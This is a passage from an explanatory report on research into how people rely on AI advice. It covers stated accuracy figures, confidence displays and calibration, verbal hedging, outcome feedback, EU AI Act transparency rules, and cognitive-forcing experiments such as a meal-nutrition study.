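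The experiments measured how often people followed the model, whether it was right or wrong, so they can't show whether stating its accuracy helps people spot errors. Under-reliance was probably a larger problem than over-reliance in this task. Nearly all participants in the first experiment were less accurate than the model, yet on average they switched to its answer in fewer than 60% of disagreements, even in the groups that had read the highest accuracy figures.

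### When a figure of 50% raises trust

People may also react simply to being shown an accuracy figure. Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked online workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones that other workers had written for an earlier study. Each condition had 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews. The model, a simple one that weights each word, was right on 87% of the reviews.

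| What participants saw | Reviews judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
| Review and prediction | 61.9% |
| Review, prediction and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Review, prediction and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| Review, prediction and a stated accuracy of 87% | 74.6% |

One sentence about accuracy therefore helped about as much as the best explanation, which highlighted the ten words with the most weight. But the highlights seem to have helped mainly by making people follow the model more often. People followed 78.7% of its predictions with these highlights, and even random highlights raised the share to 73.4%. Given the model's accuracy, the results for the real highlights imply that people followed about 79% of the right predictions and 74% of the wrong ones.

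People who read the 87% figure followed right predictions significantly more often than wrong ones, but the difference was not significant among people with the real highlights. This is only weak evidence that the figure helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones, since a difference can be significant in one group but not another by chance.

Lai and Tan then showed other participants the same predictions with a false accuracy figure of 70%, 60% or 50%. People who read the 50% figure followed the predictions more than people who saw no figure, and judged more reviews correctly as a result. The figure should have led them to ignore the predictions, because a model that is right half the time on a question with two equally common answers is no better than guessing.

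For another group, the researchers added that 50% accuracy means the model "is correct 5 out of 10 times". People in this group followed the model about 10% less than those who saw only the percentage, and were about 7% less accurate. They no longer differed reliably from people who had seen no figure. Lai and Tan point to earlier research in which people understood frequencies better than probabilities.

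The false 50% figure improved people's judgments only because the model was much better than stated and the people were barely better than chance.

Later experiments give mixed evidence on how general this reaction is. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) had 175 adults compare the sizes of crowds and identify similar-looking animals with a model's help. All four kinds of information they gave about the model made people trust its recommendations more. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), another experiment on detecting deception, neither written guidelines nor an accuracy statement raised trust significantly. Designers still can't assume that a low accuracy figure will make users cautious.

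### Describing limitations: the skin-lesion study

A designer can also tell users about a system's weaknesses before they start. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this with 418 people in the United Kingdom, who rated an AI system's assessments of 15 skin lesions. For each lesion, participants saw the image, a score from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to be melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer), and a map of the image areas that had most influenced the score. A separate reliability score showed how closely the image resembled those the system had learned from.

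In advance, all participants learned the system's overall accuracy and the rules doctors teach for recognizing melanoma. The researchers varied the rest of the introduction across five groups. One group saw no example predictions, another saw two confident ones, another saw two unconfident ones, and another saw one of each. The fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction for the same lesion.

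For every lesion, participants rated how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it was, and how accurate they thought it was. The 10% of participants who estimated accuracy best earned a bonus. Ratings of trust and trustworthiness were almost identical, so the researchers combined them.

| Introduction | Average trust in the predictions (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| No examples | 66.8 |
| Two confident predictions | 69.8 |
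| Two unconfident predictions | 71.3 |
| One of each | 71.2 |
| One of each, with the limitations | 73.1 |

The people who learned about the limitations trusted the system most, but the only statistically reliable difference was between them and the group without examples. They had also received the most information, so the study can't separate the effect of the warning from the effect of knowing more. The order of the averages resembles Suresh and colleagues' finding that all kinds of information raised trust. The two unconfident predictions did not make people more cautious than the two confident ones.

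Ventura and colleagues use "calibration" for the distance between a person's ratings and the AI's actual performance. They calculated it against six measures of performance, including the system's overall accuracy and its accuracy on the 15 cases a person saw. The group that learned about the limitations differed reliably from the group without examples in three of the six analyses of trust and four of the six of estimated accuracy. On a 30-item questionnaire about trust in the system as a whole, no difference remained once the researchers accounted for traits such as general willingness to trust AI. Describing limitations was the only part of the introduction that affected calibration fairly reliably, and only when people judged single cases, though Ventura and colleagues call the differences inconsistent.

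The researchers also divided the lesions into five sets of 15 that differed in how often the AI was right. The set a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in the calibration of trust, and the introduction explained about another 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the predictions people encounter matter more than what they learn beforehand. This comparison probably exaggerates the influence of experience. If everyone gave a rating of 70, people who saw a set with 70% accuracy would look better calibrated than people who saw one with 50% accuracy, even though the predictions had influenced nobody. The set explained 6.4% of the variation in the ratings themselves, and the introduction explained another 5.4%.

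Participants did not steadily improve over the 15 cases. Their trust fell by about 0.2 points per case, but this trend was no longer reliable when the analysis included the introductions. The researchers could not reliably estimate how calibration changed. Participants also had little chance to learn. They could notice when the scores and the map conflicted, but because they never found out whether a lesion was melanoma, they could not discover that a confident prediction had been wrong.

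The study measured participants' opinions of the predictions, since they made no diagnoses of their own that they could keep or change. The main analyses averaged each person's ratings over all 15 cases, so they do not measure discrimination.

### Watching errors and learning the outcomes

When people see which outputs are wrong, they adjust how much they rely on the system, though perhaps not by enough. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool failed on one, three or five attempts. Participants received no accuracy figure in advance, but they saw a summary of the tool's results afterwards.

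Afterwards, participants could pay to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. They entered the most they would pay, and the computer drew a random price. If the price was no higher than the bid, they paid that price and used the tool. Under these rules, participants do best by bidding what using the tool is worth to them, so the bids measure reliance in money.

People who had seen one error bid 27 cents on average, those who had seen three bid 24 cents, and those who had seen five bid 21 cents. If the tool kept succeeding at the rate they had seen, a try would be worth 45, 35 and 25 cents respectively. Between the lowest and highest error rates, the value would fall by 20 cents, but bids fell by only 6. But participants had to write their own descriptions this time and may have doubted that they could do it well. Some may also have bid low to avoid losing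 money. Both would explain why bids were furthest below the expected reward in the group that had seen the fewest errors.

Anthis and colleagues also varied whether the errors occurred on simple or complex diagrams. Average bids were 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had expected errors on simple diagrams to discourage people more. To decide when to use a tool, users need to know its accuracy on each type of case more than its overall accuracy. A later section covers experiments that give users this information.

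Outcome feedback means showing people the correct answer after each case. This lets them learn how accurate the AI is, how accurate they are, and possibly what the AI's errors have in common. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, looked for the effect of outcome feedback in the 74 studies that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled in their meta-analysis. Only ten studies had any condition with outcome feedback. The typical study was one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback.

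The reanalysis measures what the researchers call synergy, which is the score of the person and the AI working together minus the score of whichever does better alone. This standard is demanding. In the invented example, a user who always sides with the AI scores 80, the same as the AI, so synergy is zero. To get above zero, the user has to reject the AI's answers in the cases where they are wrong. An overall accuracy figure can't help the user find those cases, but feedback might.

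| | Synergy without feedback | Synergy with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Studies with explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

The figures are in standard deviations, with 95% intervals in brackets. When people had explanations but no feedback on the outcomes, they and the AI together clearly did worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, the estimate is positive, though its interval includes zero. Feedback made no detectable difference in studies without explanations. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help only when people can learn from the outcomes how much to believe them. If so, many of the disappointing results for explanations in the previous section may be partly due to a lack of feedback in those experiments.

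The evidence for this is still weak. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. Accounting for other known differences between the studies did not change the pattern, but only 24 of the 370 results came from conditions with both explanations and feedback. An experiment that varied both explanations and feedback would be a much stronger test.

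Outside the laboratory, outcome feedback is often late or missing. A lawyer may not learn that a cited decision doesn't exist until the other side fails to find it, and nobody may ever check most of the answers a chatbot gives. Berger and colleagues expect delayed or unreliable feedback to teach people much less. A company that has past cases with known outcomes could let new users practise on them. Yin and colleagues similarly suggest having people make their own predictions first, so that they find out how good they are at the task.

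### What the EU AI Act requires

Stating accuracy will become a legal requirement for some AI systems in the European Union. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most of its requirements on "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who can get a loan.

Three articles bear on human oversight:

- Article 13 covers the instructions that a provider, usually the developer, must give to the organization using the system. They must include the accuracy that users can expect, known circumstances that could affect it and, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people.
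- Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand its abilities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, and override or stop it.
- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. Providers must declare both that level and the metrics behind it in the instructions of use, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page.

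In *Recital 74*, an explanatory paragraph that precedes the Act's articles and is reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, legislators urge providers to communicate this information clearly and without misleading statements. Lai and Tan's results suggest that one way to do so is to write "correct 8 out of 10 times" beside the percentage. However, the Act requires providers to declare accuracy in the instructions, which go to the organization, so a loan officer at a bank may never read them.

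These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as employment and credit. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

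One reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that providers can follow to show compliance. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

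## Showing a probability for each answer: three reasoning studies from 2026

A confidence display uses a number, phrase or colour to show how likely each answer is to be right, rather than giving one accuracy figure for all answers. Many models calculate a probability for every possible answer and pick the most likely one, so a designer only has to show these probabilities. Language models also calculate probabilities, for each next piece of text, but chatbots don't usually show them, so users and outside researchers often have to ask the chatbot how sure it is.

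In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared probabilities with explanations. Their participants were university students with science and engineering backgrounds, who earned 10 Israeli shekels for each right answer.

### Two studies with visual puzzles

The first two studies used a type of puzzle common in intelligence tests. Each puzzle is a grid of patterns with one missing. The solver works out the rule behind the grid and picks the missing pattern from eight options.

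In the first study, 27 students worked on up to 16 puzzles, answering each one three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after also seeing an explanation. For half of the session, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, gave the answers and written explanations. For the other half, DCNet, a neural network trained on such puzzles, gave the answers, and each explanation was a heatmap of the image areas that most affected the answer.

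| | Alone | With the AI's answer | With the answer and an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers correct | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made the students more accurate but no more confident. The explanation then raised their confidence without improving their accuracy. On the puzzles the AI got wrong, the students answered 33.7% correctly both before and after they saw the explanation. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a small benefit from the explanation.

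The students' own confidence also mattered when they disagreed with the AI. Those who had given their own answer the lowest confidence rating switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for those who had given the highest rating. Users therefore weigh any AI confidence number an interface shows against their confidence in their own answer, which is often a poor guide to whether that answer is right.

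The second study compared several kinds of support among 100 students in five groups of 20. One group worked alone, and another saw only the AI's answer. The other three saw the answer with either a written explanation, a heatmap, or the AI's probability for each of the eight options. Each student attempted ten hard puzzles, which the researchers chose so that the AI was right on six.

Students working alone got 24.6% right, and the groups with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%. The group shown probabilities did best, but the differences among the four AI groups could easily be due to chance. The groups differed more in what Cohen and colleagues call recovery, giving the correct answer when the AI's answer is wrong. The 20 students in each group saw four wrong answers each, for a total of 80 cases per group. Students shown probabilities recovered in 37.5% of these cases, and students shown written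 explanations in 16.2%. When the AI was right, students shown explanations agreed with it slightly more often than students shown probabilities (84.2%, compared with 75.8%).

The difference in recovery looks large, but a test across the four AI groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). The difference may also have little to do with probabilities, because the written explanations accompanied Claude's answers, while the probabilities came from DCNet. The researchers also selected the puzzles separately for each condition to keep the AI's accuracy at 60%, so one set of wrong answers may have been easier to recognize as wrong. Recovery also required students to find the right answer, so a student who rejected the AI's answer but picked another wrong option out of eight counted as not having recovered.

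Even if the difference is real, showing probabilities leads to more right answers than showing written explanations only when the AI's accuracy is below about 72%, based on the rates in the study.

Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accurate the final answers would have been if software, rather than the students, had used the probabilities. Their rule accepted DCNet's answer when its top probability was more than ten percentage points above the next highest, and otherwise kept the student's answer. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. The rule was no better than the students at catching errors, with recovery of 31.2%, but it accepted 95.0% of the AI's right answers. The students therefore did not make full use of the information in the probabilities. The calculation reuses the answers of the 20 students who had seen the probabilities, so it needs confirmation with new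 participants.

### The LSAT study

The third study used ten LSAT problems, and its results were very different. The AI, ChatGPT-5, was again right on six of the ten. Eighty students took part, in four groups of 20. The expert explanations came from the earlier LSAT experiment by Bansal and colleagues.

| What students saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong | Answers correct |
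|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students answered far more questions correctly with ChatGPT's explanations than with any other support, and the difference is statistically clear. They were the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%, and they accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. This suggests that the explanations helped students tell right answers from wrong ones, contrary to most earlier results for explanations. The difference in recovery, or how often students corrected wrong answers, is less certain because Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for recovery and accuracy, probably through a copying error. Even with the explanations,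 students failed to correct more than half of the AI's wrong answers.

These explanations may have succeeded partly because of their form. The researchers asked ChatGPT for a sentence or two on each of the four answer options and how it related to the argument in the problem. Readers could use these comments to compare the options, whereas the explanations in the experiment with Theta supported a single answer. The comments may therefore have made checking easier, as Fok and Weld's theory requires. Cohen and colleagues suggest another reason, that written explanations suit verbal problems better than visual ones.

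The probabilities, however, were poor. The researchers used ChatGPT's ordinary chat interface, which does not show the model's internal probabilities, so they asked it to state its confidence in each option. ChatGPT often gave a very high figure to a wrong answer. Students who saw the probabilities did no better than those who saw only the AI's answer.

The studies differed in their tasks, models, explanations and the quality of their probabilities, and Cohen and colleagues say that they cannot separate the effects of these differences. The results therefore do not establish that explanations suit verbal tasks and probabilities suit visual ones. The AI's 60% accuracy is also much lower than a current model's on most such problems. The LSAT study is best read as comparing good explanations with bad probabilities.

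### Calibration and ranking

A set of probabilities can have poor calibration, poor discrimination, or both. The earlier invented example, in which the AI is right on 80 questions out of 100 and the user on 65, shows how much calibration and discrimination each help a user. Suppose the AI comes with one of three displays.

| | What the display shows | Average gap between stated and actual accuracy | AUC | Errors found by checking 20 answers |
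|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display A | 80% on all 100 answers | 0 points | 0.50 | 4 |
| Display B | 60% on 80 answers (78 of them right) and 50% on 20 answers (2 of them right) | 38 points | 0.94 | 18 |
| Display C | 97.5% and 10% on the same two groups | 0 points | 0.94 | 18 |

Display A is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help users find errors. A user with time to check 20 answers would have to pick them at random and would find about four errors. Display B is badly calibrated, but a user who checks the 20 answers with the lower number would find 18 of the 20 errors. Display C ranks the answers in the same order as B, and its numbers are accurate.

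How well a display ranks the answers limits how much it can add, but calibration helps users who take the numbers literally reach that limit. Someone who knows they are right 65% of the time would see 60% or 50% on every answer in Display B, always prefer their own answer, and get 65 right. With Display C, they would follow the AI on the 80 answers marked 97.5% and use their own judgment on the other 20. If they are right on 65% of those as well, they get 78 + 13 = 91 right. If they were told only that the AI is 80% accurate, they could get at most 80 right.

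Developers can often correct calibration afterwards by adjusting the numbers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) point out that improving the ranking usually requires changes to the model or its training. They define "metacognitive sensitivity" as a model's ability to give its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones, and they tested how useful it is to a user.

In their experiment, 110 people watched three-second animations of falling dots and said which of four colours was most common. They rated their confidence, saw the answer and confidence of a simulated AI, and could then revise their own answer. Each person did this 100 times with one of five AIs and learned the correct answer after each animation.

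Li and Steyvers also derived how well an ideal user would do. This user knows how likely the AI is to be right at each level of confidence and follows it whenever that likelihood is higher than their own. The resulting accuracy is

c × K + F,

where c is the user's own chance of being right, K is the share of cases in which they keep their own answer, and F is the share in which they follow the AI and it is right. A better ranking lets the user follow the AI on more of its right answers while keeping their own in more of the cases where it is wrong. The last column below applies the formula to a user who is right 55% of the time on every item, about the average for participants before they saw the AI's advice.

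| AI's accuracy | AI's AUC | People before advice | People after advice | Ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

People did better as the AI's ranking improved, although its accuracy stayed the same. The AI in the last row was right only 55% of the time, no more often than the people it advised, yet its users did better than those of more accurate AIs with weaker rankings. They also slightly exceeded the figure for the ideal user, which is possible because real people find some items easier than others and can keep their own answer when they feel sure of it.

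This is the clearest evidence that a confidence display can help people tell correct AI answers from wrong ones, though the conditions were favourable. Participants saw the correct answer after each of the 100 animations, so they could learn how reliable the AI's confidence was. An AUC of 0.99 is also much higher than the 0.75 to 0.78 that three language models achieved in the study by Steyvers and colleagues described below. In the group whose AI had an AUC of 0.76, final accuracy was 69%, only two points higher than with an AI whose confidence was meaningless. Even when confidence ranks the answers well, it doesn't help people who would only be guessing without the AI, unless they can check the doubtful answers in some other way. The lawyer with ten citations can look up each one in a legal database.

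### Does better calibration change what people do?

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested calibration separately. They showed 150 people a model's probabilities of rain and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Another 175 people, acting as loan officers, rated how likely they were to approve each loan, then saw the model's probability that the borrower would repay it and could change their rating. Everyone judged 20 cases and saw the outcome of each.

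The original model's probabilities were off by an average of about nine percentage points for rain and six for loans. For one group, the researchers corrected these probabilities with a standard method, which reduced the error to less than one point in both tasks. People trusted the corrected model no more than the original, and their decisions followed its predictions no more closely.

A possible reason, seen in Display B, is that the method Nizri and colleagues used raises or lowers the numbers but never reverses their order, so users learn almost nothing new about which predictions are safer. A change of a few points is also hard to notice over 20 cases.

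The researchers then adjusted the calibrated probabilities using prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge risks. According to the theory, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. If people react to "90%" as though it meant 80%, a display can show 90% when the true figure is 80%. People's decisions followed the model significantly more closely with these exaggerated probabilities than with the calibrated ones, but their reported trust did not change.

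Closer agreement with a model helps only when people would otherwise follow it too little, and Nizri and colleagues did not measure whether decisions improved. They cite a study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which overstated confidence made people more accurate, and a false accuracy figure had the same effect in Lai and Tan's experiment with hotel reviews. But these gains come from relying on the model more, not from getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, and they depend on showing users a false number. Users who later compare the numbers with the outcomes have good reason to stop believing them.

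Nizri and colleagues report that earlier experiments on confidence displays had mixed results. Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that showing a model's confidence helped people match their trust to its performance but was not enough to improve their decisions. One condition for improvement was that people had information the model lacked. Rechkemmer and Yin found in 2022 that the confidence shown for each prediction affected trust much less than the model's stated or observed accuracy did.

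### Confidence in words

Most people who use a chatbot see no probabilities and have to judge its confidence from its wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much information is lost this way. They gave 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. Most participants lacked the knowledge to judge the answers themselves.

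The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal probabilities. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. For trivia questions with short answers, they asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability it assigned to "true".

| Model | AUC of the model's probability | AUC of people's estimates |
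|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, while people reading the models' explanations did little better than guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy. The models were right only 50% to 63% of the time because the study used unusually many questions on which they were unsure, but this does not explain why people were so much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. People's scores on this task were close to the average AUC of 0.62 in the LSAT study by Fernandes and colleagues.

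In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues told the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of their internal probability. People's estimates followed the wording closely. Estimates also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations did not help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and a phrase stating confidence, a difference that could be due to chance.

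To simulate a chatbot whose wording always matched its internal probability, the researchers kept only the estimates people made when the phrase happened to match. These estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But nobody actually used such a chatbot. The real effect could be larger, because users would have time to learn that the phrases are informative, or smaller, if users stopped noticing phrases that appeared in every answer.

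Whether people would rely on an answer depends heavily on the words that introduce it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people would rely on the answer in 4% of cases when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% with "I'm completely sure it's". The rate was also 68% for "I would answer it's", which doesn't mention confidence, so people seem to treat an answer with no stated doubt as a fairly confident one.

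Such strong reactions are useful only if the model expresses uncertainty at the right moments. Suppose it expresses uncertainty about 20 answers and half of them are right. Users who rely on only 4% of those answers avoid nearly all the errors, but they also lose nearly all ten right answers unless they check them. A number such as 50% shows users more exactly how much to doubt an answer. Another option, covered in the section on reminders to verify, is to highlight the individual words where the model's uncertainty is highest.

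### Confident errors

No confidence display helps users find the errors to which the model gives high confidence. Display C marks 80 answers with 97.5%, and two of them are wrong. A user who checks only the answers marked 10% will miss those two, and has more reason to believe them than a user with no display. If one of the two is the invented court decision, the display makes the lawyer less likely to look it up.

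The LSAT study tests this problem because ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers. Students who saw the probabilities still recovered from errors slightly more often than those who saw only the answer (35.0% compared with 27.5%), but they agreed with fewer of the right answers. With 20 students in each group, neither difference is strong evidence. Cohen and colleagues conclude that users need explanations or other evidence to catch the errors that a model's confidence does not reveal.

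A model can also express doubt by declining to answer, and recent tests show how often leading models fail to do this. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a benchmark of factual questions from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it answered partially or declined to answer. The rate therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have said that it didn't know.

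Rates differ widely between models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, at maximum effort. In October, Artificial Analysis reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort, and 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. At medium effort, Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4%, tied with Gemini 4 Argon for the lowest on the benchmark. Rates can also change quickly between versions. In September, using an earlier set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra.

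The 59% is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, not among all the answers it gave. For example, suppose two hypothetical models each get 100 questions and give no partial answers. The first answers 80 correctly and has a rate of 60%, so it gives 12 wrong answers and declines eight questions. The second answers 40 correctly and has a rate of 10%, so it gives six wrong answers and declines 54. Despite the different rates, 13% of the answers users receive from each model are wrong. A small model called LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest rates on the benchmark, at 8%, but a model can achieve this by declining most questions.

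The questions are also harder than most of what people ask, because Artificial Analysis removed those that had become too easy for current models. The rate includes wrong answers that the model expressed doubt about, so it does not directly measure confident errors. Still, it shows that on hard factual questions, some of the most capable models give a wrong answer more often than they respond that they don't know. If a wrong answer comes without stated doubt, a user who takes that as a sign of fair confidence will probably think it is right.

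Confidence displays don't help users notice omissions either. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 500 people in two experiments to plan events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat. Participants could use a GPT-4 plan from which the researchers had removed an important step. In the experiment that assigned the AI's plan at random, seeing it made people more confident in the AI and themselves. People who relied on the AI's plans wrote more detailed plans but tended to miss the removed step. A probability beside each remaining step would not have alerted them to the omission, because those steps were fine.

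## Making users think before they accept: the cognitive forcing experiment of 2021

A person can accept an AI's answer without reading the explanation or the confidence figure beside it. Cognitive forcing adds a step meant to make people think before they can accept the advice, such as giving their own answer first. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors sometimes settle too early on a diagnosis that seems to fit.

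### Diagnostic pauses and checklists

Pat Croskerry, a specialist in medical education at Dalhousie University in Canada, proposed cognitive forcing for emergency departments in *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003). He argued that errors in thinking cause most wrong diagnoses there, and that doctors can learn to interrupt their own reasoning where it often goes wrong. *Cognitive debiasing 2* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) described a range of "forcing functions". The strongest make an error impossible, as when a hospital removes concentrated potassium solutions from its wards. Cognitive forcing is weaker, because doctors have to apply it consciously and may still reach the wrong conclusion after considering the alternatives.

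One example is the diagnostic time-out. In a version described in *Managing Interruptions to Improve Diagnostic Decision-Making*, the doctor pauses and imagines a future in which the current diagnosis is wrong. Checklists can also prompt doctors to ask what else the illness could be and whether they have enough evidence. Croskerry and colleagues also mention emergency doctors who don't read the nurse's notes until they have assessed the patient, so that they form their own impression first.

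The medical evidence is mixed. Croskerry and colleagues cite research in which doctors who deliberately reflected on their first diagnosis did better on difficult cases, but they also note that one attempt to teach forcing strategies had only minor effects.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied cognitive forcing to AI advice. They argue that people tend to avoid the effort of reading each explanation and using it to judge the AI's reasoning, although designers assume they will do this. Many people instead form a general impression of how competent the AI is, and may take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. If so, better explanations won't help much unless something also makes people engage with them. The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues reduced the effort of checking an answer, whereas cognitive forcing tries to make people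 put in more effort.

### The nutrition experiment

Buçinca and colleagues showed online workers in the United States photographs of meals. For each meal, the workers had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. They chose each ingredient from a list of about ten.

A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognized and four possible replacements, with the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each. When the AI was wrong, it had missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested removing something else. A careful user could catch the error by comparing the recognized ingredients with the photograph.

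The researchers compared three forcing designs:

- **Answer first:** participants made their own choice, then saw the AI's suggestion and explanation and could change their answer.
- **Wait:** participants looked at the meal for 30 seconds, while a message said that the AI was processing the image, before they saw its suggestion and explanation.
- **Ask for the advice:** participants saw the suggestion and explanation only if they clicked a button.

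Two other designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of them also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. A further condition had no AI. The analysis covers 199 people, who each used two randomly chosen designs for 12 meals per design, not counting practice. The AI was wrong on three of every 12 meals.

| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Explanation with forcing |
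|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right ingredient removed, AI right (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| AI's wrong ingredient removed | – | 64% | 48% |
| Both choices right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Both choices right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48% when people chose which ingredient to remove, and it more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that they corrected. But people without AI did much better on the meals where the AI was wrong, so forcing undid less than half of the harm from its advice. Forcing made no significant difference to performance across all meals, and people with AI still did worse than the AI alone.

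The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show which works best. People who had to click to see the advice could avoid over-relying on it by never clicking. Adding the AI's confidence to an immediate explanation made no significant difference. Every forcing design included the explanation, so the results don't show whether people used the explanation more carefully or relied more on their own judgment.

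Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed also had people answer before seeing the AI's answer, in order to measure reliance, so those experiments already included a form of cognitive forcing.

### Did forcing only make people warier?

Forcing lowered the share of wrong suggestions that people followed by 16 points, but the share of right suggestions fell much less, from about 72% to 67%. The reduction in over-reliance therefore doesn't seem to come only from people rejecting more advice of every kind, as they did with Support A in the earlier example. The table's figures for right suggestions are estimates based on the other scores and the AI's known accuracy, because Buçinca and colleagues don't report them separately for each design.

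People therefore seem to have become both warier and better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. On these figures, d′, the measure of discrimination introduced earlier, rises from about 0.22 to 0.49. Both values are low, and they are rough because some participants would have chosen the same ingredient as the AI without its help.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the AI's accuracy. At the rates in the table, forcing leads people to remove the right ingredient more often only if the AI is right less than about 79% of the time. For getting both choices right, the threshold is about 56%. These thresholds are approximate because the differences in overall performance were not significant. Still, they suggest that forcing people to think about every answer from a highly accurate system could do more harm than good. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the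 small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision, and considering the AI's uncertainty when choosing those cases.

### Who liked forcing and who benefited

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, but the average ratings only partly support this. Participants found the forcing designs more complex than immediate explanations (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale), but did not find the task harder. They were slightly less keen to use the forcing designs often (3.62 compared with 3.78) and trusted the AI slightly less (3.72 compared with 3.91), though both of these differences could be due to chance.

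The stronger evidence is that people who trusted and liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. People who already trust an AI may follow it more often whatever the design, so this doesn't prove that effective designs are unpopular. Still, designers who choose the interface users say they prefer may end up with one that hides errors.

The researchers also used a four-item questionnaire to split participants in half, into those with a high and a low need for cognition, a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. They then compared the two groups.

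| When the AI was wrong | Explanation shown immediately | Explanation with forcing |
|---|---|---|
| High need for cognition: right ingredient removed | 8% | 29% |
| Low need for cognition: right ingredient removed | 9% | 26% |
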